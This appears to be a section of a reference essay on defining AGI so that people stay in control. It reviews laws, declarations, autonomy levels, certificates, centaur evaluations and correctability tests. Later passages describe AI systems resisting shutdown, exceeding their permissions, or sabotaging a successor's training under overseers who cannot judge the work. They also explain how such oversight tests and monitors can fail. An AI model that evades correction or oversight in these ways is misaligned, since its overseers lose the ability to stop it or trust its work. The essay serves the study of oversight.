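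California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes a lack of human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In one kind, a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In another, a model evades the control of its developer or user.

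The clause on missing oversight would not cover a cyberattack that a criminal closely directs, however much damage it did. The law has no such gap for weapons of mass destruction, because expert-level help in creating them counts whether or not a person is in charge. The law also doesn't define "meaningful", so a court might have to decide whether someone who approved every step without reading it was overseeing the model.

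Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These duties don't require anyone to supervise a particular agent.

### Declarations by the UK, the US and China

On November 30, 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office reported his warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham's call for permanent control goes further than Anthropic's constitution, whose commitment to human oversight applies to the current period of AI development. But the call creates no duties for companies, and Business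 Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

President Trump and President Xi also discussed AI that month, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

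Even a treaty with this wording would have to specify who must control which decisions. The automated war machine that Gubrud warned about was under human control too, since it obeyed its government.

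## Definitions and measures that keep people in charge

A promise to keep AI under human control means little unless it specifies what people must still be able to do. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous systems" is no more specific. Some researchers would pursue a different kind of system instead. Others would keep the goal of high capability but measure and report autonomy separately.

### Goals other than an autonomous AGI

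In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single general agent. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited resources and time. The collection as a whole is general, and it can include services that develop new services. If a city wanted a bridge, one service could propose designs, another could look for faults and a third could estimate costs, while people chose among the results. Drexler expected such services to do almost everything people might want from a general agent that rewrites itself before anyone could build one.

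Users of these services lose the convenience of giving one system an open-ended goal, but they can check the defined result each service delivers before the next one starts. However, a short program could pass each result straight to the next service, and the collection would then behave much like the agent it was meant to replace. Since 2019, companies have also mostly moved away from separate services, and a single model now translates, writes code and plans.

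Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, would go further and build AI that isn't an agent. He and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part forms theories that could explain the available data. Another uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. A drug company could ask how likely a molecule is to damage the liver, but people would decide whether to run a trial and run it themselves. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

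Users would lose the ability to delegate tasks, which is what many of them are paying for, but they could restore it with very little programming. A script could prompt the model for the command most likely to finish a job, run it, report the result to the model and repeat. This is the same loop that turns a language model into an agent. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can refuse such questions or limit who asks them, but not once other people have a copy.

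Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that companies build anyway. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The acceptable probability has to be very low because agents take so many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, it could allow an average of up to about one harmful action a day. A limit of one in a million would reduce that to about one every three years, but testers would need millions of cases to find out whether estimates that small were accurate. People would still set the limit, but they would no longer judge individual actions.

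Microsoft announced its own alternative, "humanist superintelligence", in November 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, described systems that far surpass people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but stay within limits and serve human interests. He contrasted these with an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

It is hard to tell what Microsoft would give up. A system that only diagnoses disease is not general, but the company also wants to offer everyone an AI companion, which would have to be fairly general. "Within limits" is as vague as "highly autonomous", since almost any system has some limits. In Suleyman's earlier test, an AI could spend months building a business with only occasional approvals. How much oversight remains will depend on ordinary product decisions, such as which tools customers can connect and which approvals they can turn off.

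*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is the most specific proposal about what to avoid. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. The chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* in the essay's web edition describes full AGI as doing everything the most capable people do "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". Aguirre wants governments to prevent such systems, at least until developers can show that they are controllable, and to encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three properties or comes with strong guarantees of control. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a modest personal assistant can be general and autonomous without being very intelligent, and a brilliant system that only answers questions is general but passive.

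Aguirre would enforce this mainly through liability and limits on computing power. A developer whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers could escape this rule by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Governments would also limit the total computing behind any model's output, initially to 10^27 operations, and the model's running speed to 10^20 operations per second.

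The cap on total computing would become less effective as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved that quickly, a system that needed the full 10^27 operations today would need about a sixteenth of that in three years. Aguirre acknowledges this problem and accepts that doing without AGI would delay some medical advances, but thinks people with good tools would still get most of the benefits.

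With Tool AI, people could switch the system off and would also make the important decisions. Any part that acted alone would come with a justified estimate of how likely it was to fail, as in other safety-critical industries.

The exemption for passive systems is the weakest part of the plan, because customers can make a passive system active with a script, while they can't easily make a narrow system general or a weak one highly capable. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily turn into an autonomous one. Possible remedies include training models with little ability to plan and building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. A regulator could also count a system as autonomous if a short script would make it so.

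### Assisted evaluation

If users can add autonomy to almost any capable system, it helps to know how independently the system could work. Feng and colleagues designed assisted evaluation to measure this. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach the pass mark, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects its actions. In later rounds the user also gives advice, then shares the work, then leads it. The evaluation ends when the agent passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its level on their scale, where level 5 means the user only observes.

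Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent.

| Round | Help from the user | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 55 percent | Not level 5 |
| 2 | Approvals | 70 percent | Not level 4 |
| 3 | Approvals and consultation | 85 percent | Level 3 |

An ordinary benchmark would report only the 55 percent. The assisted evaluation also shows that this agent is good enough to use with advice, but not with approvals alone.

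However, the level depends heavily on the pass mark. The same agent would be at level 5 with a pass mark of 50 percent, level 4 with 65 percent, and level 2 at best with 90 percent. A company could raise an agent's level of autonomy just by accepting worse work. The level also depends on the user, because an expert's advice might lift the score to 85 percent when a beginner's would lift it only to 72. Small samples can also put an agent at the wrong level. With 100 tasks, an agent whose true success rate is 78 percent would reach an 80 percent pass mark in about a third of evaluations.

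Running every round is expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the agent probably belongs, then adding or removing help. They also allow another AI to play the user, which is cheaper but reveals less about how people would behave.

A more serious problem is that the evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, not whether it accepts supervision. For example, developers might build an agent to consult its user before every major decision, but to make its best guess and continue if nobody answers. If this agent scores 90 percent alone, it gets level 5 in the first round, even though it would have consulted a user who was there.

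An equally capable agent that strictly waits for approval would fail the first round, because nobody approves anything, but it would pass the second and get level 4. A weaker agent that passes only because its user rejects its bad ideas would also get level 4. The level therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that follows a rule from one that makes mistakes.

A small change to the test would help. In some rounds, the user could refuse a request without giving a reason, change the instructions halfway through, or order the agent to stop just before it finished. The evaluator would record whether the agent complied, separately from whether it completed the task.

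### Certificates and permissions

Feng and colleagues also propose an autonomy certificate, which partly addresses this weakness. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or METR, with evidence that the agent never operates above a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own private tests and then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Other developers, and even other agents, could read the certificate before working with the agent.

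A certificate concerns how an agent behaves, so a highly capable agent that reliably consulted its user could be certified at level 3. But Feng and colleagues suggest checking a developer's claim with assisted evaluation, which could put the same agent at level 5. A certifier would need to have a user present from the start and record whether the agent consulted them even when it didn't need to.

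Keeping certificates up to date would be difficult. A developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's specifications changed, for example when it gained a tool for editing databases. The specifications include its prompts, and one sentence in a prompt can change how often a model checks with its user. Few agents in use would have a valid certificate if every edit by a customer invalidated it, but if edits didn't count, the certificate might not match the agent in use. Certifying limits that software enforces, such as an approval step the agent can't skip, would be more practical because those limits hold regardless of the prompt.

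Companies can also set such limits for themselves. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. It gives every agent one rating for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do.

| Level | What the agent can do | What the company may allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provide a result when called | Single tasks that a person starts |
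| 2 | Help people make decisions | Advice, with people taking every action |
| 3 | Use tools to complete defined tasks | Multistep work under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Work toward a goal within fixed limits, with no supervision of each step |
| 5 | Run an entire operation | Decisions under policies that people set in advance |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it could get. They then consider whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. If the risk is too high, they move down a level and reassess. If it is too high even at level 1, the agent needs a redesign.

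ExxonMobil has applied this to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of level 4, but the company permits only level 3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps oilfield engineers, who have about 20,000 written reports to review each year. It is capable of level 3 but is allowed only to give advice, because nobody can undo installing the wrong equipment at the bottom of a well.

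The first system also illustrates a difficulty with Drexler's services, because reviewers who rated its parts separately would have underestimated it. Each part has only level 3 capability, but together they reach level 4, since the system can find a gap, work out the cause and start the repair without new instructions.

The two cases show that a large company can use the framework. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the cases demonstrate its effectiveness in managing risk, but they report no errors or incidents and don't compare the systems with similar ones that had more freedom. The framework doesn't test whether an agent stays within its permission. Agents can't be assumed to do this, since OpenAI shelved a model that reportedly had trouble with it. Separating the ratings doesn't by itself keep people in charge, because a company can still grant level 5, which Zheng and colleagues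 nickname "mind off".

### What workers want from agents

Under ExxonMobil's framework, the company decides how much an agent may do alone, but the people who currently do the work may have different preferences. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 U.S. workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks that people do on computers, such as analyzing a loan applicant's finances.

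Each worker first talked aloud about their job and how they might use AI. They then rated tasks they knew from their own work. For each task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do it for them entirely. A second rating used the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a task needs a person:

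| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the agent does everything |
| H2 | Minimal input |
| H3 | Equal partner, with better results than either could get alone |
| H4 | Input that the agent needs to succeed |
| H5 | Continuous involvement |

Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks for what agents could do at the time.

Workers' average rating of how much they wanted automation was above the midpoint for 46.1 percent of tasks. Their most common reason for wanting it was to free up time for more valuable work. But few averages were strongly for or against automation. About 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6 percent averaged 2 or less. When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28 percent expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45 percent didn't trust AI to be accurate or reliable, and 23 percent were afraid it would replace them.

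On the Human Agency Scale, equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2 percent). Shao and colleagues also matched startups from the investment program Y Combinator to tasks the startups might automate. Forty-one percent of the matches involved tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate.

These results are good evidence that investors and workers have different priorities, but weaker evidence about how much control workers want. Shao and colleagues call the second rating the "desired" level of human agency, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A nurse might think that an AI could draft a care plan effectively on its own and still want the right to reject it. The scale can't record that preference because, like assisted evaluation, it measures need for help.

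The averages are also rough. The survey collected 7,016 ratings, so the typical task had at most about eight raters. The experts agreed only moderately, and their assessments of what agents can do are more than a year and a half old.

*JobBench* (2026) used the survey to build a benchmark of 130 tasks, across 35 occupations, that workers had said they wanted to delegate. The best of 36 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9. The benchmark gives developers a reason to work on tasks that people want to hand over, but it doesn't change how closely anyone supervises the agents that do them.

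### Testing people and AI together

Most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should more often test the two as a team, which they call a centaur evaluation. They expect such tests to shift AI development from replacing people to helping them, a shift Brynjolfsson had already urged in *The Turing Trap*.

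Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's website, explains how such an evaluation works. The organizers decide who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. They also set budgets for computing and for human time. The team's performance is

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the amount of computing, *L* is the number of minutes the person spends, and *f* depends on the AI model. Setting *L* to zero gives the AI's score alone, and setting *K* to zero gives the person's. An evaluator can also calculate what each extra minute of human time adds. If a model scores 55 alone, 85 with 30 minutes of a person's time and 88 with an hour, the first half hour adds a point a minute and the second adds a tenth of a point. A manager could use these figures to decide how long a person should spend on each task.

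In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) also propose measuring whether people learn from the AI, rely on it to the right degree and feel in control. They point out that tests for dangerous abilities often already evaluate a person and an AI together, for example by measuring whether the AI can help someone build a biological weapon. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so they suggest testing early versions alone, using AI models to simulate people for later ones, and saving real participants for systems close to release.

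Adding a person can change which model looks best. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the same 397 tasks, from rebooking flights to writing research proposals, both alone and with a simulated person as an equal partner. For four of the five models, the table gives the share of research and coding tasks each completed.

| Model | Research, alone | Research, with partner | Coding, alone | Coding, with partner |
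|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 percent | 66.7 percent | 39.1 percent | 52.2 percent |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.7 percent | 40.0 percent | 36.5 percent | 44.3 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 percent | 0 percent | 26.1 percent | 52.2 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0 percent | 20.0 percent | 20.0 percent | 28.7 percent |

Working alone, DeepSeek-V3 led GPT-4.1 by six tasks to four on a set of only 30 research tasks, but with a partner it did far worse than GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 usually delivered a finished research proposal without involving its partner much, and none of its proposals passed. On coding, Claude Sonnet 4 benefited more from having a partner than any other model did.

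GPT-4.1 completed fewer airline tasks with a partner than without one. When the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point instead of waiting for questions, GPT-4.1 completed 27 research and coding tasks that it had failed with an equal partner, but failed 13 that it had completed with one.

These models are old, and a language model simulated the person. The tasks also favored partnership, because the designers often gave the simulated person information that the agent lacked. On 35 tasks with actions that required authorization, the share that agents handled safely rose by an average of 26.9 points. This comes closer to testing whether agents accept supervision, but some of the improvement was automatic because an agent working alone had nobody to authorize its actions.

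*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models and 45 experienced human participants on programming tasks, separately and together. The models alone solved 0.67 percent of the tasks, the participants alone solved 18.89 percent, and the participants working with AI solved 31.11 percent. This is good evidence that some tasks benefit from teamwork, but not that many do, because *CentaurEval* included only types of task that AI models almost always failed alone. This selection also ensured that the models would score low. Better models will solve some of these tasks unaided, and the designers will then have to find new ones.

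Doing a job well and helping with it also seem to be different skills. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had models either do seven work tasks themselves or write advice for a weaker model that did them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best did not give the best advice. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the others. A person might have ignored bad advice more easily than the weaker model did, or might have trusted it more.

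Centaur evaluations give developers a reason to build AI that explains itself and asks good questions. But they justify a person's involvement only while the person improves the result, which may not last. In advanced chess, people eventually made their teams worse. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that a fairly small model, GPT-5-mini, beat untrained people on a set of 1,886 questions, including ones about detecting deception, and that it is still unclear where human judgment adds anything to the best models. Once an extra minute of human time adds nothing to the score, a centaur evaluation gives a company a reason to remove the person. Shareholders, by contrast, have a vote because they own the company, even though their vote may not improve its decisions.

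### A definition in three parts

None of these measures covers everything that a claim about AGI should include. Assisted evaluation measures need for help, ExxonMobil's framework records permission, and centaur evaluations measure joint performance. A better definition would state capability, permitted autonomy and demonstrated correctability separately. The following draft is this reference's own synthesis. It borrows the separation of capability from autonomy in *Levels of AGI*, permission from Zheng and colleagues, and acceptance of correction from research on corrigibility:

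*An AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled adults on most of a stated set of cognitive tasks, whether or not people supervise it. Anyone who claims to have built one must also report what it may do without approval and how reliably it has accepted correction in tests.*

| Part | What the developer reports | Example: an agent that maintains a hospital's website |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Its score on the stated tasks, next to people's scores under the same conditions | It completes 70 of 100 weeklong jobs, and experienced engineers complete 65 |
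| Permitted autonomy | What it may do alone, who decided this and when the permission ends | It may edit a test copy, but a hospital engineer must approve changes to the live site; the permission lasts 90 days or until the model changes |
| Demonstrated correctability | How often it obeyed orders to stop, change course or accept a refusal | It obeyed all 3,000 orders in an outside test |

In the capability test, a script would approve every request for permission. A system that has to ask would therefore get full credit for its work, but a weak system couldn't raise its score with help from a skilled supervisor. The agent that scored 55 percent alone, 70 percent with approvals and 85 percent with advice would get roughly 70 percent. If a task left out a necessary fact, both the system and the people it was competing with could ask for it.

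Under this definition, only capability determines whether a system is AGI. A laboratory could keep an approval step without it counting against the system, and would get no closer to AGI by removing it, though it might under OpenAI's Charter. A system that met the capability standard but resisted shutdown would still be AGI, but its correctability result would show the danger and should stop anyone from deploying it.

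The correctability test has to give the agent a reason to disobey, because stopping an agent that has nothing left to do proves little. For example, testers could order the agent to stop when it is one step from finishing a job that its training rewarded it for finishing. The test also needs many trials. If an agent obeys all 3,000 stop orders, testers can be 95 percent confident that it disobeys less than one in 1,000. That rate may be good enough for one website, but if 10,000 copies each received one stop order a day, as many as ten a day could still disobey.

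Zheng and colleagues limit an agent's permissions according to its capability. This definition would also limit them according to its correctability, so an agent that could run an entire operation but sometimes ignored refusals would get no more freedom than a much weaker one. The developer shouldn't run the correctability test itself, since it gains from a good result. The main practical objection is that three results are hard to fit in a headline, and a company could announce the first and play down the others. A contract or law that used the definition could prevent this by treating the claim as incomplete without all three.

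### A system whose work people can't check

Suppose in 2028 a laboratory uses an AI to do research, and nobody can follow its methods. The AI proposes a change to how its successor is trained, and the laboratory's best scientists can't tell whether the change is an improvement, a mistake or sabotage.

People can measure only part of the system's capability. They can grade work whose results they can test, even if they don't understand how the system produced it. A computer can check a formal proof that no person could read, and a trial can show whether a drug works. But there may be no such test for a 20-year research strategy, or for a claim that the system's successor will be safe. The developer would have to report these abilities as unknown. The system could still qualify as AGI if it did well enough on tasks with testable results.

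Correctability is where the draft runs into trouble. The system may obey every order to stop, but people no longer know when to give one. The share of harmful actions that they prevent is roughly

*d* × *c*

where *d* is the share that they recognize in time and *c* is the share of their orders that the system obeys. The draft reports only *c*. Anthropic's paid testers refused just 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. With overseers like that, a system that obeyed 99.9 percent of orders would still carry out about 86 percent of its harmful actions. For the AI researcher, *d* could be close to zero.

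The off-switch game leads to a similar conclusion. In the earlier example, a robot is 60 percent sure that an action is worth 10 and not −20. If it defers to a person who can't tell which is true and decides by tossing a coin, the result is worth

0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = −1

on average. That is better than acting at once (−2) but worse than doing nothing (0). Perfect obedience to an overseer who can't judge the work is therefore not enough to make the work worth the risk.

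The third part of the definition should therefore include how often overseers recognize harmful actions, as well as how often the system obeys. Testers could measure recognition by planting mistakes in the system's work and counting how many the overseers catch with the AI tools they normally use. This would work well for a coding agent but less well for the AI researcher, because testers can plant only mistakes they understand, and the real ones may be much harder to find. If overseers missed many of the planted mistakes, that would be a clear reason to restrict the system, though catching most of them would be only weak evidence that they would catch real ones.

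That change makes the definition usable. The AI researcher may well be AGI, but no one has shown that people can correct it when they can't judge its work, so it should not be allowed to act on that work. It could still prove theorems, suggest experiments for people to run and make changes in a sealed environment where they could do no harm. It could not alter its successor's training until people had some way to tell a good change from a bad one. People might have to go without its most valuable work for years, and a competitor that accepted the risk might pull ahead.
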